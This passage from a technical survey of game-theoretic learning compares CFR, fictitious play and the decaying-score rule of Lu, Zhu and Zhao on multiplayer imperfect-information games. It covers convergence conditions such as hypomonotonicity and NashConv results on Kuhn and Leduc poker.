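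These two numbers bound how much a strategy can lose when its opponents come from other training runs. The bound was between 1.89 and 3.05 times the actual loss, and it covers only opponents trained in the same way. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on shared conventions, the fit was much worse and strategies from different runs played badly together.

CFR is not necessarily the best choice for multiplayer games either. Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, compared the basic versions of the two algorithms for various numbers of players and strategies and found that fictitious play approximated Nash equilibrium better. Ganzfried warns that this may not hold for other versions or other games.

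### Decaying scores with many players

Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2023), in *Score-Based Equilibrium Learning in Multi-Player Finite Games with Imperfect Information*, designed a score-based rule for games with any number of players. It accumulates the averaged advantage, without the counterfactual weight, and lets the scores decay:

$$\dot y_i(I,a) = \eta\,\big[A_i(I,a) - y_i(I,a)\big], \qquad \pi_i(a\mid I) = \frac{e^{y_i(I,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{y_i(I,b)/\tau}}.$$

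Each score is a weighted average of past advantages, with more weight on recent ones. The constant η sets only the speed of learning, and the temperature τ determines the possible rest points. At a rest point, every score equals the current advantage, so play is an agent quantal response equilibrium.

Lu and colleagues aim for a Nash distribution, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game with an entropy bonus. On a tree, a player's total bonus depends on which information sets the player chooses to visit, which complicates comparing two strategies. They therefore define two variants that weight the entropies of both strategies by the same reach probabilities. One variant takes these probabilities from the equilibrium strategy, and the other takes them from the strategy it is compared with. They prove that a Nash distribution of either kind is a rest point of the learning rule.

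For the converse, that a rest point is close to a Nash equilibrium, their theorem assumes that each player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own action probabilities. The payoff is linear, and therefore concave, if each player moves only once. It usually isn't concave if a player moves twice on the same path, because it then contains products of the player's own probabilities. For example, the lone player who can stop for 4, or continue and choose between 10 and 0, has the payoff 4(1 − *p*) + 10*pq*, where *p* is the probability of continuing and *q* that of taking the 10. This payoff is not concave.

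This assumption is unnecessary on finite trees with perfect recall. At a rest point, the strategy at each information set maximises the average advantage plus τ times the entropy, and the average advantage of current play is zero. With *n* actions, no other choice at that information set can have an average advantage above τ log *n*. So, by the identity for the gain from a change of strategy, a new strategy's total gain is at most τ log *n* times the largest number of moves the player can make in one game. Lu and colleagues get the same bound from concavity.

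The theorem about convergence to a rest point π* has a different condition, called local hypomonotonicity:

$$\sum_i \big\langle \pi_i-\pi_i^*,\; A_i^{\pi}-A_i^{\pi^*}\big\rangle \;\le\; \mu\sum_i \|\pi_i-\pi_i^*\|^2 .$$

The brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries over all of a player's decisions and actions. The constant μ measures how strongly the game pushes players further in the direction they have already moved. If the inequality holds in a region that the dynamics never leave, and μ is smaller than the temperature, the current strategies converge to π* from any starting point in that region.

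In the café game without taxis, μ is 1, so the theorem guarantees convergence only at temperatures above 1. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because the dynamics also converge at lower temperatures. Above 0.5 the friends end up choosing at random, and at 0.25 they typically settle on one café, which each then picks about 98% of the time. The theorem covers any positive temperature in one-move zero-sum games, where μ is 0, but μ can be nonzero in zero-sum trees because the averaged signal lacks the weight that makes the players' terms cancel.

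Lu and colleagues state their theorems for games with simultaneous moves, and describe their poker experiments as going beyond the theory. (One can turn a sequential game into a simultaneous one by giving waiting players a single dummy action, but the game still has to meet the hypomonotonicity condition. Every finite tree meets it at a high enough temperature, where play stays close to uniform, but such a rest point may be far from a Nash equilibrium.)

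All four methods were tabular, used full passes through the game tree, and ran for the same number of iterations. The table shows the final NashConv of the current strategy for the decaying-score rule and of the average strategy for the other three.

| Game | Information sets | Decaying scores | CFR | Fictitious play | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 2 players | 12 | 0.00025 | 0.00024 | 0.00013 | 0.00015 |
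| Kuhn poker, 3 players | 48 | 0.00032 | 0.00040 | 0.00007 | 0.030 |
| Leduc poker, 2 players | 936 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.048 |
| Leduc poker, 3 players | 13,878 | 0.052 | 0.466 | 0.198 | 0.540 |

In three-player Leduc poker, the new rule's NashConv was a ninth of CFR's. But in MacQueen and Wright's CFR runs, no player could gain more than 0.017 by deviating, so NashConv was at most 0.051, which is the value the new rule reached. The comparison is rough, because the number of iterations and perhaps the rules of the game differ, but it suggests that the new rule's advantage may come from the particular CFR run used as the baseline. The experiment does show that current strategies can get close to equilibrium in a three-player game of this size without averaging.

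In two-player Leduc poker, the strategies converged at temperatures of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.025 but oscillated badly at 0.02. Lu and colleagues recommend a binary search for the lowest temperature that still converges. At 0.025, the bound above allows a NashConv of about 0.22, more than ten times the value in the table.

*Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation* (Lu, Zhu and Zhao, 2025) adds a moving reference strategy to the same rule. Each stage converges exponentially fast if the temperature exceeds the hypomonotonicity constant. If the sequence of stages also converges, and a version of the rule without a penalty has a single rest point, the limit of the sequence is an exact Nash equilibrium. On finite trees, the assumption of a single rest point is again unnecessary, because an action with a positive advantage at the limit would keep gaining probability from stage to stage. No theorem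 gives conditions under which the sequence of stages converges.

In tests on three- and four-player Kuhn poker, 20 stages of this method reached a lower NashConv than CFR+, regularised Nash dynamics and magnetic mirror descent with a moving reference. With four players, the current strategies of regularised Nash dynamics and of a predictive version of CFR+ oscillated. The average strategies of CFR+ converged in both games.

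### Identical interests

If all players receive the same payoff, every score-based rule in this family improves it. Let *V* be the common payoff and *w*(*I*) the weight that the signal puts on the averaged advantage, which is 1 for the averaged signal itself. With softmax and no decay,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_I \rho^{\pi}(I)\,w(I)\sum_a \pi(a\mid I)\,A(I,a)^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The players can't cycle, but they can converge to an equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another one. Suppose Player 1 can stop, which pays both players 4, or continue and let Player 2 choose between 10 and 0 for both. If Player 1 initially continues 10% of the time and Player 2 initially picks the 10 only 10% of the time, the two signals lead to different equilibria, as in the entry game, with both players getting 4 under the counterfactual signal and 10 under the averaged one.

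Fictitious play has a convergence result for such games when players use local best replies. The game has no chance moves, and players see only the path that play actually took. At each information set, they record how often its owner has chosen each action there. A player who has to move picks the best action on the assumption that all other moves, including the player's own, follow these frequencies *f*. The optimality gap at an information set is

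$$G_f(I) = \max_a V(\text{play } a \text{ at } I,\ \text{otherwise } f) - V(f),$$

which is the largest trajectory advantage there. The result requires that in any round in which play does not visit *I*, the gap at *I* does not increase:

$$G_{f_{t+1}}(I) \le G_{f_t}(I).$$

Each visit to *I* raises the common payoff under the frequencies by about the gap divided by the number of visits so far. Since the payoff is bounded, the gaps at the visited sets shrink to zero. The condition stops them from growing again between visits as the frequencies elsewhere change.

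The condition holds in all games of perfect information. It also holds if, at every information set with several nodes, either every move ends the game or all moves lead to the same information set. The gap at an unvisited set then shrinks by the factor *t*/(*t* + 1) in round *t*.

In the limit, no player can gain by changing a single decision. Such a limit is a Nash equilibrium if no player moves twice on the same path, but may not be one otherwise. The lone player who starts with a 10% frequency of taking the 10 also ends up stopping for 4 every time here.

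A version with fading memory and inertia doesn't need the condition on gaps. Players give recent moves more weight, and when their last move at an information set is no longer a best reply, they still repeat it with some fixed probability. If all final payoffs differ, play settles on a single path with probability one in any such game with identical interests. This path, too, is stable only against changes to one decision at a time. *Actor-Critic Fictitious Play in Simultaneous Move Multistage Games* (Perolat, Piot and Pietquin, 2018) proves that a sampled form of fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in cooperative games with several stages, where players don't need to know each other's strategies or rewards.
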